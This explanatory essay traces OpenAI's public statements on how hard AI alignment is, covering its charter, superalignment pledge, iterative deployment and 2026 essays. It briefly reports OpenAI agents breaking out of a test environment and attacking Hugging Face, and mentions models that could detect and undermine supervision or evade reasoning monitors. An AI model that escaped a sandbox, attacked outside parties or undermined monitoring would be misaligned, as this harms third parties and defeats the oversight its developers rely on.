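# How hard OpenAI has said AI alignment is, from the 2018 charter to late 2026

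## What alignment means and how a company can say how hard it is

OpenAI, the American AI company that makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. One obstacle to that mission is alignment, the technical problem of getting very capable AI systems to do what people want. OpenAI has published its views on alignment since 2018, and its account of how hard the problem is has changed several times. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving it within four years for systems much smarter than people. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no AI lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Whether this is a change of mind depends on what each statement was about and who made it.

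### The basic terms

Alignment means getting an AI system to act on the intentions and values that people want it to act on. Suppose a user tells an assistant to free up disk space, and it deletes the only copy of the family photographs. The assistant is misaligned in a small way, because it followed the instruction but not the user's intention. Misalignment requires neither consciousness nor malice, as OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), pointed out in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* also distinguishes misalignment from misuse, in which a person uses an obedient system for a bad purpose such as a phishing scam.

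OpenAI has defined alignment more broadly at some times than at others. In 2023 it asked how to make systems much smarter than humans "follow human intent". In 2026 Pachocki described alignment as getting the AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards, and said that in the long run he cares most about whether a system's principles carry over to situations its training never covered. That requires much more than obedience, so part of OpenAI's apparent growing pessimism may come from using a broader definition.

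OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns what work a system can do rather than how it thinks. In a 2023 footnote, OpenAI said it chose the word "superintelligence" to stress "a much higher capability level" than AGI.

### Why human ratings stop working

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the technique that turned raw language models into usable assistants. People look at several answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such judgments to predict what a person would prefer. Training then repeatedly adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The process measures only whether a person would think an answer is good, not whether it is.

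The difference hardly matters for a cooking recipe, but it matters for a 50,000-line program that handles drug orders in a hospital. Suppose raters compare a hundred pairs of such programs, and one program in each pair is sound while the other has a hidden fault. If the raters can find the fault, they will nearly always choose the sound program, and training will move the model towards sound code. Otherwise they must judge by what they can see, such as a tidy layout or a confident explanation. If they choose the tidier program, and that is the faulty one in 60 of the hundred pairs, the ratings favour faulty code by 60 to 40 and training makes such faults more common. Hiring more raters does not help, because they all miss the same faults.

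The rating can be written as R = Q + E, where Q is the real quality of the answer and E is the rater's error. Random errors average out over many ratings, but errors that depend on how an answer looks do not. A model trained to raise R will raise E whenever that is easier than raising Q.

In 2023, OpenAI concluded that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", and that RLHF and similar techniques would therefore not scale to superintelligence. A footnote added that these techniques could also fail if a model's good behaviour in training did not carry over to use, or if a capable enough model detected the supervision and undermined it.

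By 2026, AI systems had taken over much of the rating. Pachocki reported that an AI usually evaluates the model's actions against a written specification or a model of people's preferences. This handles the volume of work, but someone still has to make sure the AI judge is right. Research on how to judge work that people cannot judge unaided, often with help from AI, is called scalable oversight.

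### Four questions in one

Someone who asks how hard alignment is may want to know whether a solution exists at all. The essay *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* sets out a scale in which each level is defined by the techniques that would be enough to align a sufficiently powerful system. It warns that strategies that are necessary if alignment is easy become dangerous if it is hard. For instance, releasing a system and fixing its faults afterwards is sensible if the faults appear while people can still fix them, and disastrous otherwise. Overestimating and underestimating the difficulty are therefore both harmful. OpenAI's leaders have mostly written as if a solution exists, and the 2023 announcement called alignment "a tractable machine learning problem".

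How much research alignment needs is a separate question from whether it can be solved, since a solvable problem could take five years or fifty. In *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist called alignment "a hard research problem" and said that their researchers would need AI systems working alongside them to make fast progress on it. Their statement concerns the work needed and leaves open whether that work will succeed.

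The difficulty of alignment also depends on how much time there is to solve it. Eight years of alignment research is manageable if superintelligence is ten years away, but even three years is too long if superintelligence is two years away. In this sense, anything that speeds up AI development makes alignment harder, even when the technical problem stays the same. OpenAI raised this concern in its charter, which warns of a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions." Its *Research acceleration* (2026) also acknowledges that the company cannot assume safety work will keep pace with capabilities.

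Finally, developers have to apply a solution after finding it. A developer may not use a method that doubles the cost of training if a rival skips it. Altman and Pachocki conceded that commercial and national competition create incentives that are "hard to escape". In his own essay, Pachocki calls for widely mandated safety standards, which would still be needed after a research breakthrough.

The answers also depend on which system OpenAI is discussing. Pachocki wrote in the same essay that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just begun to release, was significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that alignment remained unsolved. These claims are consistent because he was comparing two existing models but warning about much stronger ones.

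### Five forms of statement

A company can say outright how hard it thinks alignment is, or imply it through a deadline, a share of its resources, a promise to stop under some condition, or its conduct. Scholars of international relations have long studied how outsiders should read the intentions of a party that may have reason to mislead them. CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, applied their answer to AI in an October 2023 report on "costly signals", meaning statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down. The loss may come in advance, in instalments, or only when the sender breaks its word.

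By that standard a direct claim is weak evidence, since it is easy to make. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) offers a useful check, which is to ask how hard it would be to send the signal without doing what it stands for. "Alignment is hard" fails this check completely. A claim carries more weight when it is specific and unwelcome to the person making it. Pachocki's essay includes such a claim, and other researchers can test it. OpenAI has mainly checked its models by reading their written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and he reported that the company's evaluations show it can rely on this less and less.

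A deadline gives people a date on which to check a company's progress. Jan Leike, the head of alignment at OpenAI in 2023, restated the four-year goal as "mid-2027" in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. But a goal is not a forecast, since a research manager may pick a date with a one-in-five chance of success to focus the team. OpenAI said at the time that the goal was incredibly ambitious and that success was not guaranteed. Its test for success was also loose, requiring that a solution include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community.

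In the same announcement, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike called this the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on it until then. The share is evidence that OpenAI gave alignment priority, but poor evidence of how hard it thought the problem was, because a company might spend little on a problem either because it thinks the problem is easy or because it does not care about it. The phrase "secured to date" also fixed the amount as of July 2023, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the pledge would come to 2 percent of the new total. Fortune (2024) reported, from a half-dozen sources familiar with the team's work, that the team never received the promised computing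 power.

A promise to stop is more useful to an outsider, because it describes the circumstances that the company itself regards as too dangerous. In an early example, the charter says OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and would help it instead. The weaknesses of such a promise are that it may be unclear who decides when the condition has been met, and that the promise may not last until then. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the second problem for the United States government, and its reasoning applies fairly well to a company. A public promise holds only if breaking it would lose the company more than it would gain. Suppose a broken promise would cost a company $1 billion in lost trust. The promise is safe while the gain from breaking it is $100 million, but worthless once the gain is $100 billion, which is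 what a company with a decisive lead in AI might think that lead is worth. Patell and Guest add that the people who decide can be replaced or can change their aims. Both signatories of the 2023 announcement had left OpenAI within a year.

Conduct is the hardest of these to fake and often the hardest to interpret. In the summer of 2026, after its AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The company gave something up by pausing, which is evidence that it took the danger seriously. But the pause relates to the security of the test environments at least as much as to alignment. OpenAI disclosed that when it then restricted work on its strongest model, researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models.

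A company that thinks alignment is very hard may keep building AI because it expects its rivals to. Pachocki gave nearly that reason when he said that OpenAI works towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, although he does not think greatly accelerated research is the right collective choice. Continued development therefore does not show that a company's warnings are insincere, though critics often infer that it does. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, for example, Landymore (2026) sarcastically wished that someone were in a position to do something about the pace of progress. Conduct reflects beliefs about competitors as well as alignment, so an outsider cannot tell from conduct alone how hard a company thinks alignment is.

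### Incentives to reassure and to alarm

OpenAI needs customers, investors and staff, who are easier to win if the central safety problem looks solvable. It expressed its 2023 optimism in what was partly a job advertisement. OpenAI called the problem tractable in the same paragraph where it invited machine learning experts to apply, and it told them they could make "enormous contributions".

A company also has reasons to sound alarmed. Warning that a product might endanger the world implies that the product is powerful, and strict rules can burden small competitors more than large firms. Lehane's post answers part of the suspicion about rules, because it asks for ones that bind only a handful of well-resourced laboratories. Securities law provides another motive, since a company that wants to sell shares to the public has to disclose what could go wrong. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled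 out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing by Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. These motives overlapped for OpenAI in June 2026, when both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public within the same fortnight, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*.

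A single statement can both warn and reassure. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman said that shifting focus to safety would have a cost, but that it was worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. Such motives are no reason to think a statement is false, but they make its tone less informative than its details.

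### Who speaks for OpenAI

Posts without a named author, such as *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), are the clearest cases of OpenAI speaking as a company. Readers can hold the organisation to these posts regardless of who runs it.

Posts signed by OpenAI's leaders are less clearly company statements, because they appear on OpenAI's website but may mix company policy with private opinion. The most important of these leaders are Altman; Greg Brockman, co-founder and president; Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist until 2024; and Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, writes "we" throughout, yet TechRadar remarked that the document deliberately carries Altman's name alone. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI published two posts at once. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, pointed out that one had the institutional byline,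 while the other, which had the stronger warnings, was Pachocki's. Pachocki uses "we" for what OpenAI does and "I" for the judgment that no lab has solved alignment. Three days later Lehane cited Pachocki's essay with approval when setting out company policy, which makes it closer to an official position, but not quite one.

A document can also carry more authority than its signatures suggest. Leike and Sutskever signed the 2023 announcement, but it committed the company's computing power, which two employees could not have done in their own names. By contrast, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), which opened a blog on OpenAI's website, carries a notice that the blog's posts convey their authors' views and not the organisation's.

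Research papers by OpenAI staff do not set policy, but they report what particular models did under particular conditions. Within the limits of what the researchers measured, they are often better evidence of how hard alignment is than any essay. Former employees can say things that current employees might not, but their inside knowledge ends when they leave, and several have since joined or founded competing companies. Fortune's sources on the missing computing power were anonymous, so readers cannot assess their motives.

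### Timeline

- 2018: OpenAI, charter.
- August 2022: post on OpenAI's approach to alignment research, by Leike and two colleagues.
- February 2023: post on planning for AGI, by Altman.
- 5 July 2023: OpenAI, *Introducing Superalignment*, by Leike and Sutskever.
- December 2023: research paper on weak-to-strong generalization, by the Superalignment team.
- December 2023: first version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities.
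- May 2024: public posts by Leike on leaving OpenAI.
- March 2025: OpenAI, *How we think about safety and alignment*.
- October 2025: livestream with target dates for automated AI research.
- 6 November 2025: OpenAI, *AI progress and recommendations*.
- 26 April 2026: Altman, *Our principles*.
- 8 June 2026: Altman and Pachocki, *Built for broad benefit*.
- 6 September 2026: OpenAI, *Research acceleration*.
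- 6 September 2026: Pachocki, *An Alien Mind*.
- 9 September 2026: Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.
- 21 September 2026: OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*.
- 30 November 2026: OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Brockman and "OpenAI".

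## The 2018 charter: safety as a question of time

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit research laboratory. The document, about 400 words long, treats AGI safety mainly as something developers need enough time for. Altman had written about the same problem much more darkly three years earlier.

### Before the charter

In *Machine intelligence*, a two-part post on his blog in 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought disaster was more likely to come from indifference than from malice. A machine working towards almost any goal could use resources that people depend on, and it might wipe them out much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them harm. He wrote that it "may not be possible" for humanity to survive such a machine.

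The second part was about what governments could do. Altman suggested that past a certain point developers should have to work on computers with no network connection, and that a person should have to approve each step when software improves itself. He doubted that such rules would prevent anything except accidental errors. Making them work would take a huge amount of technical research, "if it is possible at all", and he thought this research had almost nothing in common with the AI work of the time. He wanted the research to start at once, even though he believed superhuman machines were probably decades away.

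Altman made these direct claims about difficulty before OpenAI existed. A commenter on *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, a repost on the forum LessWrong, trusted them because neither Altman's money nor his reputation depended on AGI yet.

The founders sounded more hopeful about OpenAI itself, which they launched in December 2015. In *My path to OpenAI*, Brockman described "moving humanity to safe human-level AI" as a problem he could happily work on for the rest of his life. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that many AI systems would restrain the occasional bad actor, just as good people collectively contain the few dangerous ones. The blogger Scott Alexander answered in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) with a fable in which the authorities, afraid that one country will monopolise atomic weapons, send every household instructions for building one. In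 a passage that the Future of Life Institute reposted, he also complained that people kept discussing who would "use" a superhuman intelligence, as if it were a microwave. Giving everyone a copy would not make people safer if nobody could control it.

By 2018 OpenAI had moved some way towards Alexander's position. It wrote in the charter that it published most of its AI research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns.

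### The long-term safety clause

In the charter's four-sentence section on long-term safety, OpenAI first commits itself to "doing the research required to make AGI safe" and to getting other developers to adopt that research. Adoption matters because an accident at a laboratory that ignored the research could harm everyone. The word "required" implies that some amount of research would be enough but doesn't indicate how much.

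OpenAI then says it fears that "late-stage AGI development" will become a race that leaves no time for adequate precautions. It does not define "adequate".

OpenAI's promise to stop competing and start assisting follows from this fear, but it applies only to a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" rival that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI promises nothing about a reckless rival, presumably because helping one would make matters worse. It also promises nothing about its own conduct if it is ahead, so the clause would not require it to wait until its precautions were finished.

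The last sentence leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements" and gives a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Success presumably means that the rival builds AGI. If the rival's chance of finishing were the same every month, an even chance over two years would mean about a 29 percent chance of finishing within the first year (1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.29), which would leave OpenAI's staff less than a year to join the project, learn its systems and help make them safe. The trigger also depends on a forecast. Two well-informed people could put the rival's chances at 40 and 60 percent, and OpenAI does not say who would decide between them.

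OpenAI wanted others to notice these commitments. Jack Clark, then its strategy and communications director, attached the full charter to his testimony to a US House subcommittee on 18 April 2018. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), he called for a norm that would make it easier for private companies to publicly commit to such standards.

### The argument under the promise

OpenAI introduces the promise with the word "therefore" but does not set out its reasoning in the charter. The missing steps are fairly easy to infer. Research can make AGI safe, but some of the work has to wait until near the end of development, because nobody can test precautions on a system that does not yet exist. A developer in a close race cannot do that work without letting a rival overtake it. If the runner-up drops out and helps, the leader gains time and people.

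How much this promise helps depends on how far behind the other competitors are. Suppose the final precautions take nine months and OpenAI is three months behind the leader, so the leader cannot finish them before OpenAI catches up. If OpenAI drops out and the next competitor is twelve months behind, the leader has enough time. But if the next competitor is only four months behind, the leader gains one month and is still five months short. The promise therefore works best when there are only two serious contenders, or when all of them have made the same promise.

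More generally, the leader can take its precautions and stay in front only if its lead is at least as long as the time the precautions take. OpenAI's withdrawal makes the lead longer, and its help might make the precautions somewhat faster. But the time they take depends above all on how hard alignment is, which the charter does not estimate. The only probability in the document is the chance that a rival will succeed. The charter uses the word "aligned" for projects and areas of work, and never for an AI system. Someone who expected the precautions to take six months could have signed it, and so could someone who expected six years, although the second person would have had little reason to think that one competitor's withdrawal would be enough.

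The charter is therefore weak evidence of optimism. It shows that OpenAI was planning for a world in which precautions could work if developers had time for them, which is more hopeful than Altman's "may not be possible", but not that OpenAI thought such a world likely. Clark was cautious even about the systems of 2018, whose mistakes could seem alien to their developers. He told Congress that further safety research "may deal with (some of) these problems".

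### Two labs that both call themselves careful

The promise is easiest to keep when everyone can see that one careful laboratory is ahead, and harder when two laboratories are close to AGI and each regards itself as the safety-conscious one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) uses OpenAI and Anthropic as its examples of companies that have publicly committed to safe and responsible development.

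Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each have a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years. The charter commits OpenAI to help Anthropic only if Anthropic gets close first, and each company knows its own unreleased work better than its rival's. OpenAI could honestly believe it was ahead and keep competing. If Anthropic had made the same promise, it could honestly believe the same about itself, and neither would stop. If both believed they were behind, each would stop its own project and offer to help the other, which would have stopped too. An outsider with access to both companies' work could judge which was ahead, but the charter doesn't provide for one.

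The companies would also have to agree on what counts as "value-aligned". Desmarais (2026) recounts in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that Anthropic refused in February 2026 to give the Trump administration unfettered access to its AI for military use, and that OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February. Anthropic's supporters could cite the refusal as proof of its good values, while OpenAI's could answer that a responsible company works with an elected government. Companies that disagree about a question like this can each sincerely believe that the other does not qualify for help.

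They also have a strong motive to look for one. Desmarais put Anthropic's valuation at $800 billion in April 2026, about the same as OpenAI's. As a non-profit laboratory in 2018, OpenAI could have stood aside at little cost to investors, but by 2026 doing so would have endangered hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI also cannot keep the whole promise on its own. It can stop competing, but it can assist a rival only if the rival is willing to open its systems to its largest competitor.

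This case may arise soon. A September 2026 report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, cited an interview in which Altman predicted that before 2027 OpenAI would have something in-house that met his own idea of AGI. If he is right, a rival of similar strength would probably also meet the two-year trigger. OpenAI could still reply that the rival had not come close *before* OpenAI did.

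### Leading in order to be heard

In the charter's section on technical leadership, OpenAI says that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, and that advocating good policy and safety would not be enough. There is a reasonable case for this, since safety researchers learn more from the strongest systems than from weaker ones, and governments and other developers listen more to a laboratory that builds them. The promise to stop competing with another project and assist it also depends on OpenAI being near the front, because a laboratory that is far behind does not lengthen anyone's lead by withdrawing.

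The objection is that a laboratory at the cutting edge is one of the competitors that shorten the leader's lead. In the invented example, the leader lacked time for its precautions because OpenAI was three months behind. By staying that close, OpenAI would help create the race it feared, and its promise to drop out would partly repair damage it had helped cause.

OpenAI's defenders can answer that other companies would race anyway, so a careful laboratory near the front changes who leads more than it changes the pace. Pachocki made a similar case in 2026 when he defended OpenAI's work on self-improving AI as the only way to stay at the frontier. Whether this argument holds depends on how rivals respond. If they would have moved just as fast without OpenAI, its presence does little harm and gives a cautious developer some influence. If they speed up because OpenAI is close behind, every developer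 has less time for safety. The charter offers no evidence about which of these is true.

The careers of OpenAI's own people count somewhat against the defence, because people who shared a worry about AGI, and in some cases an employer, ended up in competing companies instead of one joint project. In 2015 Altman wanted regulation to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and he thanked Dario Amodei in particular for reading drafts of the posts. Amodei and Clark worked at OpenAI and then left to help found Anthropic.

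OpenAI has since described competition more favourably. On 30 November 2026 it wrote that, from a commercial perspective, competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. In the same post it called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### From the charter to "Our principles"

The charter gained some legal standing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. California's attorney general agreed not to object, on conditions that OpenAI accepted in writing. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) states that the new company "will publish" the charter, which it describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. This explicitly requires only publication, although Not For Private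 Gain reads it as a stronger duty to adopt the charter. OpenAI must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before its non-profit parent consents to a change in the company's mission, but the agreement does not list changes to the charter among the events that require notice.

Six months later, on 26 April 2026, Altman published *Our principles*. The five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The document is more than twice as long as the charter but uses the term AGI only twice, compared with twelve times in the charter. It contains no promise to stop competing with anyone or to assist them. The charter focuses on the last stage before AGI, while Altman writes about "each successive level of AI capability" and the time society needs to adapt to it. He traces this approach to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had been nervous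 about releasing.

The closest thing to the old promise is a sentence under resilience, where Altman says he expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to make sure they have "sufficiently solved serious alignment, safety, or societal problems before proceeding further". This is an expectation rather than a commitment like the charter's clause, and Altman doesn't specify what would trigger it. OpenAI would also no longer have to give up its own project, because the developers would work on the problems together.

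In one respect, though, Altman's new sentence concedes more about the difficulty of alignment. Under the charter, OpenAI would stop because a rival was close to AGI. Altman now describes a delay that lasts until developers have solved a problem well enough, which implies that they may build systems with dangerous capabilities before they know how to align them. The sentence also covers the case where OpenAI is in the lead, which the charter left out, but it gives no test for deciding when a problem has been solved well enough. OpenAI made more detailed statements on slowing down later, in the autumn of 2026.

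Altman did not explain why he left out the assist promise, although he wrote in the same document that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles changed. A remark on his personal blog that month, which Desmarais quotes, suggests one possible reason. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is to share the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. On that view, it would be a mistake for the leading laboratories to combine their efforts in a single project, even a carefully managed one.

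OpenAI has not withdrawn its promise to step aside for a safer project, so Desmarais's conclusion that it would no longer do so goes further than the evidence. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found the charter still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact, but said the company had given little public sign of how it regarded the obligation. It asked OpenAI to confirm the commitment and describe what it had done to prepare for it. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) had already named the five new principles as the ones that guide its work.

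### The word "safely"

Critics have paid more attention to a change in OpenAI's mission statement. In its yearly tax filings for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI gave its mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025, the mission was only to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of non-profit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the change. According to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), he took it, together with the restructuring, as a signal that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of the safety of its products. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign website, repeats the charge that the company quietly removed safety from its mission.

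The history of the wording weakens this charge. Gioino writes that "safely" had appeared in every earlier filing, but the texts she reproduces contain it only from 2022. Earlier filings used the phrase "safe AI technology" instead. The new sentence is also the mission OpenAI had set out in its 2018 charter. OpenAI said it had rephrased the mission "to serve the same goal" and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". Under the agreement with California, the non-profit's legal mission, as defined in its certificate of incorporation, stayed the same through the restructuring.

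Ebrahim's other point, that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety if neither mission mentions it, holds up better. The California agreement makes the wording more important, because the company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security. They could reasonably conclude that a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity, but also that delaying a useful model deprives people of its benefits. The mission gives them no rule for weighing the two. The agreement does keep a separate check, a safety committee of the non-profit's board that can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

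## Iterative deployment: learning about safety by releasing systems

Iterative deployment means releasing increasingly powerful AI systems to learn from their use and give society time to adapt. Altman, who traces the approach to GPT-2, called it one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out. The approach assumes that a developer cannot predict every danger in advance but can find the dangers by putting systems to use while mistakes still do little harm.

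### The staged release of GPT-2

*Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) presented GPT-2, a model OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI published only a version less than a tenth of that size, because it feared people would use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It expected that other researchers could reproduce the model, and mainly hoped to give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

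In May OpenAI changed its stance and adopted what it called staged release, MIT Technology Review reported. It would publish progressively larger versions and study the effects of each before releasing the next. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August, and it shared the larger models privately with research partners.

The partners' findings affected OpenAI's decisions. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72 percent of one group judged news articles written with GPT-2 credible, against 83 percent for real New York Times articles. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. A later Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the August version. Releasing the full model therefore seemed to add little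 risk, and OpenAI did so in November. By then another partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI did learn between releases, but the lessons were about misuse. The partners studied what people might do with GPT-2 and how well software could detect its output, which has little bearing on how hard it is to make a model follow people's intentions. The method also depended on other developers not moving much faster. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

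### The dispute over what GPT-2 meant

OpenAI reinterpreted this history in its March 2025 post on safety and alignment. It argued that if AGI arrives in a sudden jump, developers can only practise for it by treating today's systems with more caution than their apparent power calls for. OpenAI wrote that it had taken this approach with GPT-2. It now expected AGI to arrive gradually, in which case developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

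Miles Brundage, who had co-written the 2019 announcement and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected publicly. He said that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and that no part of it was based on expecting a sudden jump (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage, although he was defending his own work. In its February announcement, OpenAI gave misuse as the reason for holding the model back and did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. In May it added that a staged release would give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects of each release, which is close to a definition of iterative deployment. Brundage's "100%" is a slight exaggeration, since OpenAI began by withholding the model and adopted the staged release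 three months later.

Brundage and OpenAI also disagreed about whether the caution had been excessive. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he conceded that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but argued that this did not make it responsible given what people knew then. Altman's 2026 remark that the fear was, in retrospect, "a misplaced worry" is compatible with this. Suppose that in February 2019 an immediate release had a 5 percent chance of causing $100 million of harm, while nine months of delay would cost $1 million in lost research. Waiting would be the better choice, because the expected harm of $5 million exceeds the cost of delay, even though there would be a 95 percent chance that the release would have done no harm and the worry would later look misplaced.

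Brundage's larger fear was that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. That would be a bad rule if alignment is hard, because the evidence might arrive at the same time as the harm. OpenAI did not adopt such a rule in the post, and it wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But a company that sees its past caution mainly as a mistake will probably demand more evidence before it is cautious again.

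### The argument of 2023

In February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI published Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its fullest argument for iterative deployment. Altman writes that what seems right in theory often turns out more strangely in practice, and that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. His footnotes, which the Alignment Forum reproduced in *Sam Altman: Planning for AGI and beyond*, give two examples from OpenAI's history. The company had not expected scaling up its models to matter so much, and it had wrongly believed at first that it should release everything it made. These errors concerned strategy rather than alignment theory, but they give OpenAI a reason to distrust its own foresight. If Altman is right about theory, alignment is harder in one important respect, because nobody can finish the work through theory alone before building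 the system.

The argument is optimistic mainly because of its second premise, that developers can learn about future systems from the failures of current ones. Altman said OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Learning this way is enough only if dangerous failures first appear in a milder form and at least some of the fixes also work on stronger systems. OpenAI weakened the premise in 2025, when it called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

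Altman also argues that society needs time for people to experience the benefits and drawbacks of AI, for the economy to adjust, and for governments to write rules. He adds that slowing down might be important for this purpose even if alignment did not require it. If he is right, solving the technical problem would not be enough, though his argument doesn't show how hard that problem is.

Finally, he claims that gradual release supplies both the knowledge and the time, through "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". For this to work, developers have to notice, understand and repair a fault before they release a system in which it would do more damage. If each repair takes three years and a much stronger model appears every year, unrepaired faults accumulate however much the developers learn.

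Altman said he wanted to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which nobody could try again after a serious failure. In his essay he is therefore fairly pessimistic that anyone could align a powerful system at the first attempt, but hopeful about making many attempts with weaker systems.

### Whether release gains time or uses it up

Scott Alexander, who had criticised OpenAI's founding plans in 2015, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He argued that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", because the research and money behind them bring dangerous systems closer. Forecasters on the site Metaculus had recently moved their estimate for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, which would leave alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander suspected that they had overreacted. The shift also doesn't reliably measure OpenAI's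 effect, since some forecasters may just have learned that AI was further along than they had thought.

His more damaging point was that Altman's argument does not support the speed of OpenAI's releases. A developer who wanted society to adapt would release one system, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot for its Bing search engine in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Altman's argument gives a good reason not to build in secret and release everything at once, but many slower schedules would also avoid that.

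Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to come soon and for progress after it to be slow. An early AGI would have less spare computing hardware to use, so its successors should improve more gradually and researchers should have longer to solve the safety problem by experiment. Altman also thought an early AGI would make coordination between developers easier.

Alexander reconstructed a related argument about competition, in which careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones. If the careful developers slowed down now, alignment researchers would spend the two extra years on weak systems. The researchers would learn more if the developers kept their lead and slowed down just before dangerous systems arrived. Alexander doubted that anyone could keep such a lead, because Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable models within months of OpenAI's. The alignment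 researchers he had talked to also said that existing systems already gave them as much work as they could handle. If so, releasing a stronger model adds more work than they can keep up with, at least while the number of researchers stays the same.

Alexander also considered whether a frightening but limited early accident might unite governments and researchers in time to prevent a worse one. Such a warning would be far more useful five years before the real danger than five months before. He doubted whether governments would respond sensibly, and whether companies that had been racing until then would give up profitable products.

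Altman had partly conceded the point about competition. He listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of release and wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the downsides began to outweigh the benefits. He gave no criterion for deciding when they did. One reader of the Alignment Forum copy thought they already did, arguing that ChatGPT had massively accelerated the race and made it harder for developers to coordinate.

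### Failures that stay hidden or cannot be undone

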